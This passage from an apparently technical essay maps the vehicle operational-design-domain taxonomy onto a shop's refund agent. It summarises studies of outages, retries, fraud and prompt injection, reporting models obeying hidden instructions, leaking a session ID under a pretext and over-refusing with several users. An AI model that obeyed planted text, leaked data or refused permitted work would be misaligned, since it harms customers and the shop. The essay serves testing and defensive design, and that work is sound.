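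Suppose the courier's tracking page takes 12 seconds to load because the courier's server has too many visitors. The orders database and the payment interface still respond normally, so the slowness is a property of one resource and belongs in that resource's ODD entry. If the cause is instead congestion on the shop's own internet connection, the tracking page, the payment interface and the inbox all slow down, and the condition is ambient. The agent sees the same 12-second wait in both cases, so the harness has to check the other services to tell them apart.

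The shop can check its logs for signs that failures share a cause. Suppose the courier's website and the payment interface are each down for 1% of all minutes. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for 0.01% of minutes, or a little under an hour a year. If the logs show both down together for 0.5% of minutes, or nearly two days a year, the services probably share a cause, such as the same cloud provider. The shop can include joint failures in its tests before it identifies the cause.

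Whether a condition is ambient depends on what counts as one resource. When the courier's website crashes, thousands of tracking pages disappear at once, so the crash would be ambient if each page counted separately. Counting separately operated services is better, because the pages share an owner and usually a server. An agent that uses only one service can then never meet an ambient condition, which is reasonable because it has no other service to use instead.

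The criterion also disagrees with the vehicle standards in places. Khastgir lists areas where tall buildings block the positioning signal as "interference zones", which are scenery, even though one cause affects every vehicle there. A software equivalent is a company firewall that slows down all outside websites every day of the year. Since the firewall stays the same throughout any assignment, it is more like a building than like rain. The criterion therefore needs a second part: the condition must be able to change during the longest assignment that the ODD permits. (Load that the agent causes itself, and a connection that is its only route to its resources, fit more than one category and come up again later.)

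### Units and sample limits

The ISO draft requires an objective measurement for every attribute. Rainfall is a good model because its measurement states an interval and an area. Khastgir suggests bands of 2.5 to 7.6 millimetres per hour for moderate rain, 7.6 to 50 for heavy rain, and 50 to 100 for violent rain. The draft also allows a limit on duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. In software, the equivalent of the area is the list of services the measurement covers.

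The limits below are examples for the refund agent, which uses four services: the orders database, the courier's website, the payment interface and the inbox.

| Condition | Unit | Sample limit | Ambient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency (time from request to full response) | Seconds | Median up to 2 and 95th percentile up to 10, over 5 minutes, across all four services | If the services slow down together |
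| Load | Share of capacity in use | Up to 80% on the shop's own network, averaged over 5 minutes | Yes, on shared equipment |
| Rate limit | Requests allowed per minute | At least 60 on the payment interface | Rarely |
| Outage | Share of failed calls; minutes without a successful call | Up to 1% of calls over a day; up to 2 minutes at a time | If it affects several services |
| Stale data | Age of the record | Parcel status up to 60 minutes old | Only if services share a delayed copy |
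| Time of day | Clock time and time zone | 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. UK time | Yes, indirectly |

Latency, like wind, needs a peak value as well as an average. A gust, which Khastgir defines as the highest three-second mean, can push a vehicle sideways even on a day when the average wind is mild. The 95th percentile serves a similar purpose for latency. If it is 10 seconds, about five calls in every 100 take longer.

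Load is harder to use because the shop can measure it on its own network but not on the courier's servers, where it can see only the resulting latency. The ODD should therefore limit load only where the shop can measure it.

A rate limit caps how many requests a customer may send to a service. It is more like a speed limit than weather, because the owner sets it in advance and it usually applies to one service. Khastgir attaches speed limits to road types, which are scenery, and a published rate limit could likewise be listed in the entry for the payment interface. A rate limit is more like weather if the provider lowers it without warning when demand is high.

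Stale data often produces no error message. If the courier's website still shows "in transit" three days after the parcel arrived, the agent may refund a customer who has the goods. The harness can enforce a limit on the age of data only if each record has a timestamp, so the ODD should require timestamps.

Time of day matters to vehicles largely because of light. For the refund agent, it is a proxy for other conditions, such as evening load, nightly backups and whether any staff are on duty to take over a difficult case. A shop that can measure these conditions directly may not need to limit the agent's hours.

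These limits also interact. Khastgir tells developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with a strong breeze. An equivalent for the agent is high latency with a low rate limit, because slow responses lead to retries, which use up the permitted requests.

### What a retry can repair

An average failure rate says little about an agent's chances unless the cause of the failures is also known. Suppose that an assignment needs 100 calls, enough for about a dozen refunds at the 7.8 steps per task that Emelyanov and colleagues measured. Each call has a 1% chance of a timeout, which means that the harness gives up waiting for a reply. If the failures are independent, the share of assignments that meet no timeout is

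0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If the harness repeats each failed call once, a call is lost only when both attempts fail, which has a chance of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The share of assignments that finish is then

0.9999^100 ≈ 99%

This works only if a retry still has a 1% chance of failing after the first attempt has failed. If that chance is instead c, and the calls are otherwise independent, the share that finish is (1 − 0.01c)^100. It drops to 61% when c is 50% and to 40% when c is 90%, barely better than with no retry.

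During an outage, c is close to 100%. An outage also bunches failures together, which the formula leaves out. An outage of 14.4 minutes a day covers 1% of the day, so the average failure rate per call is still 1%. At the 28 seconds per step in the same study, 100 calls take about 47 minutes, so about 4% of assignments started at random times would run into the outage and the other 96% would have no timeouts. The next table shows the share of assignments that finish under three causes with the same average failure rate.

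| Cause of the timeouts | No retry | One immediate retry | One retry after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, independent glitches | 37% | 99% | 99% |
| A separate daily outage at each of the four services | 85% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| One daily outage that affects all four services | 96% | 96% | Nearly 100% |

An immediate retry fails in both types of outage because the service is still down. A shared outage also leaves the agent with fewer fallbacks. If only the courier's website is down, the agent can work on cases that do not need it, or email the customer to say that the check will take longer, but it can do neither if everything is down. The assignments that fail in a shared outage will also all have started within about an hour of each other, so the shop's staff receive them at once.

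This is the main reason to treat ambient conditions separately in testing. A tester who makes calls fail at random reproduces only the first row, sees 99%, and may approve an agent that was never tested with all its services down at once. To test an ambient condition, the tester has to block every service at once for as long as a real outage lasts, then check that the agent stops safely and can resume later.

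The table also doesn't account for the harm that repeating a call can do. Looking up an order twice is harmless, but a payment call that times out may already have paid the customer, and repeating it could pay them again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a simple remedy in which the software around the model checks whether the action has already taken effect before repeating it. Some payment services also accept an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

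Models do not always use such keys correctly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and a superfluous one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the superfluous one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra made no mistakes in the same 40 decisions. Having the harness attach the key would be safer than leaving the choice to the model.

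### Experiments with delays and faults

#### The agent's own response time

The agent's thinking also takes time. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, tested 2025 models in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps. According to *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the benchmark, time runs continuously in every scenario, so events can happen while the model is still reasoning. Some scenarios test timing directly. In one, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab and has to order it itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The checker accepts timed actions from 5 seconds early to 25 seconds late.

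GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting solved none of these timed scenarios, but it solved 34.4% when the researchers stopped counting its thinking time. The same change raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 8.1% to 26.7%. Moving GPT-5 from its minimal to its highest reasoning setting raised its score on ordinary multi-step tasks from 31.9% to 69.2%, but lowered its score on the timed scenarios from 5.2% to zero.

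Thinking time belongs to the agent, much as speed belongs to the subject vehicle, so it is not an ambient condition under the shared-cause criterion. Slow replies from an overloaded model provider are an ambient condition, because they come from outside the agent and delay every step. Froger and colleagues used a simulated clock to keep provider outages and rate limits from distorting the results, so their figures mostly reflect the models' own speed. A shop that deploys an agent has no such protection and would need a limit on the combined delay from the agent and the provider.

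#### Mixed noise

*Gaia2* also includes noise scenarios, in which tools fail at random, the inputs that tools take can change, and irrelevant messages such as spam arrive. GPT-5 at its highest setting solved 35.4% of them, and most models solved fewer than 20%. In a separate test of different noise levels, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% with no noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% with medium noise and 8.1% with high noise.

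These results show that noise can do serious damage, but they don't show which kind is responsible, because Froger and colleagues raised the rate of tool errors and the frequency of irrelevant events together. Under the categories proposed here, a changed tool is a change of scenery and a message from another person involves a dynamic element, so only the random failures could count as environmental conditions. A single noise level in an ODD would not distinguish between these three categories.

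#### Faults on single calls

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) tested agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both from 2024, on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping tasks, for 1,280 runs in all. One part of the study injected one type of fault at a time, at a setting meant to affect 15 to 20% of calls. The agents passed 98.75% of runs with only timeouts, 97.5% with only incomplete responses and 93.75% with only rate-limit errors. They passed 96.25% of runs with a mixture of faults.

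Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but the evidence is thin. Each figure comes from 80 runs, and the number of successes ranges only from 75 to 79. His software also decided at random whether each call returned an error, regardless of how fast the agent sent requests. A real rate limit depends on that speed and lifts if the agent waits. The agent could tell a timeout from a rate-limit error only by the message, so the gap, if it is real, probably reflects how the models interpret those messages. Gupta did see agents abandon tasks after rate-limit errors instead of retrying. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports similar behaviour in GPT-5, which often explained away temporary tool errors instead of looking for a way around them.

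Because the faults hit calls independently, the high pass rates correspond to the first row of the retry table. They say little about outages.

#### Faults on every tool

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) came much closer to simulating a shared cause. They ran 25 tasks with two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three different harnesses, for 1,350 runs with and without faults. To find a realistic mix of faults, they classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of tool servers. Their software draws a fault at the first tool call of a run. Permanent faults, which made up 91% of the mix, affect every later call to every tool.

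The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model was no more robust than the smaller one. Runs with many faults scored no worse than runs with few. This is consistent with a lasting shared cause, which does its damage when the agent first encounters it. The retry calculation would also predict the contrast with Gupta's results, but the models, tasks and scoring differ too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

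The study cannot show how agents handle short outages, because only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were brief or intermittent. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that developers are more likely to report faults that persist, and therefore call their mix of faults a stress test.

The scoring is also a problem for testing an ODD. In one run, the agent told the user that the map search was unavailable and offered to try something else, and it scored zero on every measure. In another, the agent converted units from memory without calling the tool and scored 9.3 for completing the task. When a vehicle leaves its ODD, a safe stop is the correct response. A test of ambient conditions for agents should likewise credit an honest report that the tools are down.

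### One category or several

The experiments support setting a separate limit for each condition, because the remedies differ. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) changed one tool response per run and compared 12 types of fault across 120 scenarios. For the weakest of their five agents, which used a Llama model, adding retries raised success after a timeout from 3 cases in 10 to all 10. When the data was stale, the same agent succeeded in only 3 or 4 cases in 10, whatever the researchers added. In one stale-data scenario, the user asked for the current population of India and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five agents presented this figure as current, although the tool's response included the year.

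Stale data may not belong with latency and outages. It usually affects one resource, it produces no error message, and the remedy is to check a date. It seems better to list a record's age with the resource it comes from, and to treat staleness as an environmental condition only when a shared copy is out of date.

Timeouts, outages and overload have more in common, since they all interrupt or delay calls. Even so, an agent may not be able to tell why a call failed. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) made 15% of actions fail at random and measured how often models eventually retried a failed action. GPT-5.4 did so 58.6% of the time. The figure fell to 43.6% when the tools also changed what they did and other difficulties were added, because random failures had become hard to tell from permanent changes. A limit on random failures that is suitable while the scenery is stable may therefore be too generous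 during a redesign. ISO's rules for expressing dependencies between attributes would allow a stricter limit then.

None of these studies tests the shared-cause criterion directly. Gupta made individual calls fail, Mazumder and Lia altered single responses, and Iannillo and colleagues mostly broke every tool. A direct test would give the same agent the same fault for the same length of time, first on one service and then on all of them. For example, the refund agent could lose the courier's website for 15 minutes in one run and all four services for 15 minutes in another. If it recovered equally well from both, the shop could drop the distinction and limit only the length of outages.

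## Dynamic elements and the parties an agent deals with

Other road users create risks on the road, and ISO places them in its third category, dynamic elements. An agent processing a refund faces comparable risks from the people involved. A customer may lie about a parcel, or a colleague may change the order while the agent is working on it. Either can make the refund go wrong even when every service responds quickly.

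### Movable objects and actors

ISO's definition covers movable objects and actors if they can move during the driving task. A shopping trolley blown across a car park is a movable object, while a cyclist is an actor because she chooses where to go. The definition excludes anything that will move only after the task ends, such as a kiosk that the council will tow away next year. For a software agent, the corresponding period is the length of one assignment.

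The difference between objects and actors matters little in driving, because a car has to avoid both the trolley and the cyclist, and most things that move on a road have someone steering them. The trolley does not fit well under ISO's subheadings, since it is neither a traffic agent nor the subject vehicle.

In software, objects and actors separate. If a member of staff changes an order's status to "returned", the order record has changed, but only the member of staff has acted. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contains a formula that makes the distinction precise. In an environment with a single agent, the next state depends on the current state and on that agent's action:

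P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

In an environment with N agents, a_t becomes a list of N actions, one for each agent. The order record is part of the state s, and the member of staff adds an entry to a_t. The shop could treat a nightly script that closes claims after 90 days as another agent, because it changes records, or as a fixed rule about how the state changes, because it makes no choices.

An argument for keeping records and people in the same category is that the agent often sees only that a record has changed, not who changed it. If an order was "in transit" at 10:00 and is "returned" at 10:03, the agent needs to notice before it pays, whoever made the edit. One check in the harness can catch edits by staff, scripts and other agents.

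The records in the orders database can change, but the database already counts as scenery, so listing them as dynamic elements too would classify them twice. Records also call for different remedies than the parties an agent deals with. The agent can correct an outdated view of a record by reading it again, but asking a dishonest customer again may only produce a better lie. Fraudsters also adapt to the agent's precautions, which records do not do.

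It therefore seems better to leave the record in the scenery and count only scripts and parties (the people, organisations and other agents that act in the setting) as dynamic elements. This follows ISO's treatment of traffic lights. A colleague who is logged in but idle still counts as dynamic, like a parked car, because she could edit an order at any moment.

### The parties around the refund agent

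| Party | What it can change | What it can send the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Cancel an order; ask their bank to reverse a payment | Claims, photographs, requests |
| Staff | Edit or close the same orders | Instructions with real authority |
| The second agent | Edit orders; take over cases | Requests, within seconds and in any number |
| Automated scripts | Close old claims; update parcel statuses | Fixed notices |
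| Fraudsters | Whatever a customer can, often from many accounts | False claims, forged receipts, hidden instructions |

Fraudsters differ from customers only in intent, so the shop cannot tell them apart by what they can do. The table leaves out staff who only approve or stop the agent's actions, and tools that have an agent behind them, because both raise separate problems.

The shop can more easily find out who controls each party. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three levels of shared governance between agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. Open environments have no central authority.

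The shop owns the second agent, so it can rewrite that agent's prompt or switch it off. If the shop and the courier connect their agents to a joint claims platform, each can enforce only the platform's rules on the other. If a customer uses a shopping agent to write complaints, the shop can change only its own side of the exchange. An ODD could state the permitted level of control for each party, and a tester could check that level against contracts and system records.

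### Counterparts for traffic attributes

| Traffic attribute | Proposed counterpart | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Simultaneous writers | Parties that edit the same records during an assignment |
| Volume and flow rate | Messages and edits | Messages per day; edits per hour |
| Type of road user | Human, script or agent | Share of parties whose type the shop has verified |
| Special vehicles, such as ambulances | Parties with special authority | Whether the shop can confirm the authority |
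| Parked vehicles | Idle accounts with write access | Number of such accounts |
| Vulnerable road user | Person who bears the harm of an error without protection | Largest possible loss; days needed to reverse it |

#### Simultaneous writers

Other parties' edits matter to an agent only when they change something the agent relies on. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact criterion for teams of coding agents. Its system, STORM, gives every file a version number that rises with each edit. When an agent tries to write, STORM compares the current version of every file the agent has read with the version the agent read. If any number differs, STORM rejects the write, and the agent has to retry with current content. The paper distinguishes a direct conflict, where someone else has edited the target file, from a stale dependency, where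 someone has edited another file on which the agent's work relied.

The refund agent could use the same check on orders, and the share of rejected writes would then be a measure of density. Suppose that three members of staff each edit 20 of 1,000 open orders an hour, at random. During a 221-second assignment, the average in the study by Emelyanov and colleagues, the chance that one of them edits the agent's order is

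1 − exp(−60/1,000 × 221/3,600) ≈ 0.4%

Edits are not random, though. A worried customer may email the shop and then phone it, so the agent and a member of staff open the same order at the same time. If 5% of customers do this while the agent is working, conflicts could be more than ten times as common as the formula predicts. The ODD should therefore count writers on the records in use, much as traffic density is measured on a particular stretch of road.

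#### Type and vulnerability

The type of party an agent deals with affects which tests it needs. Scripts repeat themselves and ignore replies. People may take hours to answer, while two agents could exchange hundreds of messages before anyone notices. A registered key can identify the shop's own scripts and agents. A staff login identifies an employee's account, though not necessarily the person using it. For an email from outside, the type of party should often be recorded as "unknown".

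Khastgir defines a vulnerable road user as someone more vulnerable to injury than a typical driver or passenger. ISO instead calls such a person "non-protected", which applies better to software. If the agent wrongly refuses an £80 refund, a customer who paid by card may be able to recover the money through the bank, but one who paid by bank transfer may not. An ODD could permit automatic refusals only where the customer can get a human decision within, say, five days.

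An agent can harm someone who never contacts it, whereas a car can only hit a cyclist who is near it. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which an agent guards a salary database while an engineer asks about pay cuts. If the agent leaks the data, it harms colleagues who are not in the conversation. The shop should therefore also count how many people's records the agent can read.

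### Hidden identity and type

A car's sensors can usually tell a pedestrian from a lorry by size and shape. A software agent that receives an email reading "my parcel never came" may not be able to tell whether a person, a script or a shopping agent wrote it, or whether the author is honest. Reid and colleagues point out that it is becoming less safe to assume the other party is human, although some systems still depend on that assumption.

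To avoid a collision, a car mostly needs the position, size and speed of other road users. Its sensors can measure these even when they cannot detect that a vehicle is an unmarked police car or that a pedestrian is drunk. Whether the shop owes a refund, by contrast, depends on exactly the facts that a fraudster would conceal. It is also much easier to type "I am the regional manager" than to make a van look like an ambulance.

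Models may guess a user's authority from superficial cues such as job titles. Yang and colleagues gave four models conflicting requests and showed each user's job title next to a numeric authority level. In one version, they gave the most junior title the highest level and explained in the prompt that authority followed ownership of the task, not title. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was 63.6% in that version, compared with 70.3% when titles and levels agreed. The other three models scored about the same in both versions.

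An ODD should therefore describe parties by what the harness can verify. For example, it can permit "customers logged in to the account that placed the order" but not "honest customers", because the harness cannot verify honesty. Where a party's type cannot be verified, developers can test how well the agent infers it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) has agents negotiate against six families of simulated behaviour and state their beliefs about the counterpart's hidden type. Testers know the right answer because a fixed program decides the counterpart's prices and a language model only puts the program's decisions into words.

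### Instructions and persuasion

Unlike the rain a car drives through, a customer can try to persuade the refund agent to act differently. She is also the agent's user, since her request starts the assignment. Some of what she asks for is legitimate, such as sending the money to the card she paid with, so the agent couldn't do its job if it ignored all outside instructions. But she may then press for an extra £20 because the parcel was a birthday present.

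Cars also receive instructions, for example when a police officer waves traffic through a red light, but officers use a small set of signals, and engineers can test every one. Passengers can give more varied instructions, but choosing a destination is not part of the driving task. A software agent's customer can phrase a request in endless ways, invent evidence, and change the assignment halfway through.

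ISO's scheme partly solves this problem by describing the conditions in the ODD and the behaviour of other road users in test scenarios, which may include undesired behaviour. A shop could likewise permit "customers" in the ODD and put flattery, threats and forged authority in its test scenarios. The ODD would still need to state whose instructions count. For instance, a customer may choose how to receive a refund, but only a manager may approve one above the limit.

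Persuasion also takes effect over time, so a test with a single message would miss it. Yang and colleagues used false claims of authorisation, pressure and role-playing to try to get confidential information from agents that were guarding it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, which measures how well an agent withholds information from unauthorised people, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku revealed a session ID when given a pretext, while still saying that access to the vault was prohibited. An ODD for the refund agent could cap the number of messages in a conversation before a human takes over.

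### Conditions that an adversary chooses

Vehicle developers can give rare conditions less weight because rain falls regardless of a car's weaknesses, but a fraudster looks for an agent's weaknesses and exploits them. If p is the share of ordinary claims that belong to one kind, and f is the agent's failure rate on that kind, then the overall failure rate with ordinary customers is the sum of p × f over all kinds. A fraudster who knows the agent's weak spot sends only the kind with the highest f, so the failure rate on the fraudster's claims is that f, however rare the kind is among ordinary claims.

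The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of claim | Share of ordinary claims (p) | Wrongly paid (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing single parcel | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| Order split into two parcels | 1% | 2% |
| Parcel "left with a neighbour" | 0.1% | 60% |

The agent wrongly pays about 0.18% of ordinary claims. If a fraudster sends 50 claims about neighbours, the agent wrongly pays about 30 of them, which could cost £3,000 at the £100 limit. A tester who drew 1,000 ordinary claims at random would have a 37% chance of seeing none about neighbours.

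Driverless cars face hostile behaviour as well. A pedestrian who knows that the cars always brake can step in front of one for fun, but he has to be there in person, he takes a physical risk, and he stops one car at a time. A fraudster can try hundreds of variations from another country and then reuse whichever works. This difference in effort, risk and scale is large enough to change how a shop should test.

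If a party can bring about a condition, the shop should estimate the agent's failure rate within that condition and ignore how rare the condition has been. The shop could exclude neighbour claims from the ODD until the agent handles them reliably. It also needs a limit on total losses, because a fraudster may find a weakness that the testers missed. That limit depends on how fast the agent can spend.

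### The agent as its own dynamic element

The description of operating conditions includes the subject vehicle itself. The simplest explanation is that the vehicle meets the definition of a dynamic element, since it moves within the ODD. Including it is also practical because its safe speed depends on the other conditions. Khastgir suggests that listing the vehicle's manoeuvres can help to define a reduced mode for bad weather, heavy traffic or an internal fault.

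The first reason also applies to the refund agent. It edits the same orders as the staff, so for them it is another source of changes to those orders. The second agent also has to treat the refund agent as a party.

Speed is harder to translate. A car's speed largely determines how far it travels before it can stop. The equivalent for an agent is how much it does before someone notices a fault, which is its rate of action multiplied by the time taken to notice. At 221 seconds per refund, the agent can make about 16 refunds an hour and pay out up to £1,600. If staff notice a fault after 20 minutes, the loss is at most about £540, or £5,400 if the shop runs ten copies of the agent. This loss grows in proportion to the rate of action, unlike a car's braking distance, which grows with the square of its speed.

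The right measure for a rate limit depends on its purpose. Actions per minute matter when the agent might overload a service, and spending per hour matters when it might pay the wrong people. Records changed per hour would suit an agent that edits a database. Each limit has to cover all copies of the agent together. The £100 limit per refund doesn't limit the rate, because it restricts only the size of each payment.

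Khastgir gives the example of a lower speed in rain. The shop could similarly allow £500 an hour while staff are on duty and £100 an hour at night, when nobody is likely to spot a problem. A minimum speed may also be useful, since slow reasoning alone made models miss deadlines in the Gaia2 benchmark.

One objection to this placement is that an agent's rate is a restriction the harness enforces rather than a condition the agent encounters. The objection applies equally to the vehicle standards, since the same is true of a car's maximum speed. For an ODD writer, it matters more that the limit appears somewhere and can depend on other attributes.

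### Experiments that change the parties

The best evidence on parties comes from experiments that keep the task the same and change who else is involved.

#### A user who also acts

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates technical support for a mobile phone company. The simulated customer can check and change settings on the phone, and the agent has to guide the customer through the repair, for instance by asking them to turn off airplane mode. In a comparison version of the same tasks, the agent controls everything itself. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks with the active customer, 18 percentage points less than in the comparison version. For o4-mini, the drop was 25 points.

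The agent without a customer also received a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success, so the customer's presence was not the only difference. In 3 of 50 conversations, an error by the simulated customer made the task impossible, which might account for about 6 of the 18 points. The models date from early 2025, so the direction of the effect is a better guide than its size.

The type of customer seemed to matter too. Agents tended to do better with a patient office administrator than with a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming. With no description of the customer, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. Barres and colleagues assigned the descriptions to tasks at random, so the tasks differed between groups. Even so, a shop that tests only with calm, articulate customers may overestimate its agent.

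Customers seeking refunds can also act on the shared system. If a customer asks her bank to reverse a payment while the agent is processing her claim, she may receive the money twice. Tests with a simulated customer who only answers questions would not reveal this problem.

#### More businesses to choose from

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which agents for customers deal with agents for restaurants or building contractors. One experiment with 100 customers and 300 restaurants measured consumer welfare, the value of orders that met the customer's needs minus the prices paid. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

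An ODD should count the available businesses separately from the parties an agent deals with, because most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they saw.

The order in which parties replied had a stronger effect. Agents accepted the first proposal 60 to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third, so a fast business had a large advantage over a better one. A harness could reduce this bias by holding replies until a deadline and then showing them in random order.

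Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses use fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. The same party can therefore be within one agent's ODD and outside another's.

#### Several people with a say

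Yang and colleagues tested how well agents arrange meetings when each participant speaks for themselves. When they repeated the tasks with the same calendars and constraints but a single organiser answering for everyone, success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points across four models. On tasks where all availability was known from the start, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 94.4%. Keeping track of several speakers was evidently a large part of the difficulty. In a separate test, success rates fell as groups grew from 2 to 20 people.

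Adding parties does not always make an agent less safe. When the same researchers reran their test of confidential information with only one person speaking, Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score rose from 78.3 to 89.6. GPT-5.2's fell from 100 to 68.1, while its success in serving authorised people rose from 60.3 to 99.5. GPT-5.2 apparently refused too often when several people were speaking and not often enough when there was only one. A shop therefore cannot assume that an agent will find it easier to pass a test with one customer at a time.

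Changing the model that simulates the parties can affect results as much as changing the number of parties. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker model to simulate the meeting participants, success fell by 3 to 28 points, although the agents and tasks stayed the same. An ODD test report should therefore name the model used to simulate the parties.

#### More agents on the same job

Studies have found different effects from adding agents. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a test that increased a group from 10 to 20 agents and left the other settings unchanged. Most models completed more tasks in total, but pipeline efficiency, a measure of how well agents turn requests into submitted work, fell from 99.8% to 73.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% with o3-mini.

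Liu and colleagues found the opposite for teams writing code under STORM's version checks. When the maximum number of writers rose from two to eight, the average share of tests passed per project rose from 71.3% to 87.1%, at a little over twice the cost. These writers shared a manager and a goal, and each had its own files, so they were easier for an agent to deal with than customers and fraudsters.

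A comparison with up to four writers suggests that how they coordinate matters more than how many there are. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a single agent passed 66.4% of tests per project. A team whose members were told to keep to their own files passed 65.4%, a team with separate copies of the project passed 63.8%, and a team with version checks passed 82.5%. But even with the checks, teams based on Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse than a single agent on this measure.

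Some of the apparent effect of extra parties may come from longer input, because each party adds text. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) controls for this with neutral filler that keeps the total input the same length for every team size. Comparisons between different kinds of task are less informative. In *AgentWorld* (2026), models solved 0 to 50% of coordination tasks and 50 to 100% of survival tasks, but the tasks themselves differed, so the gap does not isolate the effect of other parties.

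For the refund agent, a limit on simultaneous writers makes sense only if the report of that limit also states how the harness handles conflicts. The shop might allow four writers on the same orders if the database rejects outdated edits, but only one if it does not.

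## Elements that belong to two categories

Version checks protect the orders database from outdated edits, but they don't stop an email from persuading the agent to pay a refund it should refuse. The email is a resource because it stays in the inbox and the agent can reopen it later. It can also influence the agent much as the customer would in a live conversation. Under the tests proposed so far, it counts as both scenery and a dynamic element.

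This is a problem if the three categories are supposed to form a partition, a division that puts every element in exactly one category. The argument against them has two premises:

1. In a partition, every element belongs to exactly one category.
2. Some elements of an agent's setting meet the tests of two categories.

If an element passes the tests for two categories, an ODD writer has to change the tests or let the categories overlap. ISO seems to expect categories that don't overlap, since its 2022 draft tells people to put each added attribute in the "correct" group.

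The first premise is true by definition. The second can hardly be true of scenery and dynamic elements in driving, where "non-movable" and "movable" are opposites. In software, however, one element can pass both tests. A lasting address and a stable structure make it scenery, and it can also act on the agent, which makes it a dynamic element. Five cases show how often this happens.

| Element | One category | Another category | Closest case in driving |
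|---|---|---|---|
| Text that the agent may follow | Scenery, as a resource | Dynamic, because it does a party's work | Police officer's signal; road sign |
| Tool with an agent behind it | Scenery, as a resource | Dynamic, as a party | Crossing gate with a keeper |
| Files and memory that the agent writes | Scenery, as resources | Dynamic, as part of the subject vehicle | Ruts that a car leaves in soft ground |
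| Slowness that the agent causes | Environmental, as latency | Dynamic, as the agent's own rate | A car's own part in congestion |
| Network connection | Environmental, as connectivity | Scenery, as the only route to resources | The only bridge to an island |

### Text that works as an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts text into material that an agent will read, so that the model takes it for an instruction. According to Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report from the United Nations University Institute in Macau, the material can be a web page, an email, an attachment or a tool's reply. If the page is listed as a resource and its author as a party, the text still needs its own entry to cover its influence, because the author does not have to be present for the text to mislead an agent. For example, a product review could mislead an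 agent three years after the reviewer closed the account.

Models now resist most of these attacks. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness to injection through outside content, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80%, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). They scored 99.99% and 99.79% on tests of whether a model obeys the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions.

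Attacks seem to succeed more often when the text arrives through a resource. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in chat and 3.77% of attacks through tools and outside content, roughly 75 times the rate. The two sets of attacks may have differed in other ways too.

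A failure rate of about 3% is still high when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt against GPT-6 Sol had an independent 2.87% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed is

1 − 0.9713^50 ≈ 77%

OpenAI used an automated attacker built for this purpose, so an ordinary fraudster would probably be less successful. The shop still cannot treat its inbox as harmless scenery.

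Driving has a milder version of the same problem. A speed limit sign is scenery that also carries an instruction, and a prankster could put up a false one. Vehicle engineers can handle this by listing every valid sign and police signal and ignoring the rest, but the shop could receive far too many different sentences for that to work.

### Tools with an agent behind them

The refund agent might check parcels through a tool that the courier provides. Today, a simple program may answer each request by looking up a row in a table. Next month, the courier could replace that program with an agent at the same address without changing the tool's description. The program is scenery, but the courier's agent is a party because it can choose its answer, ask a question in return or pass the request to someone else.

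This case does not support the second premise, because being unsure of something's category does not mean it belongs to two. The tool's interface is a resource, and whatever answers the requests is either a program or a party, though the shop may not know which.

The uncertainty still affects what the ODD should permit. If the harness accepts only one of six parcel statuses, an agent behind the tool can report the wrong status but cannot argue for a refund. If the harness passes on free text, the tool's output needs the same precautions as an email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats unintended engagement with messages from external agents as a separate topic, alongside deception and disobeyed restrictions.

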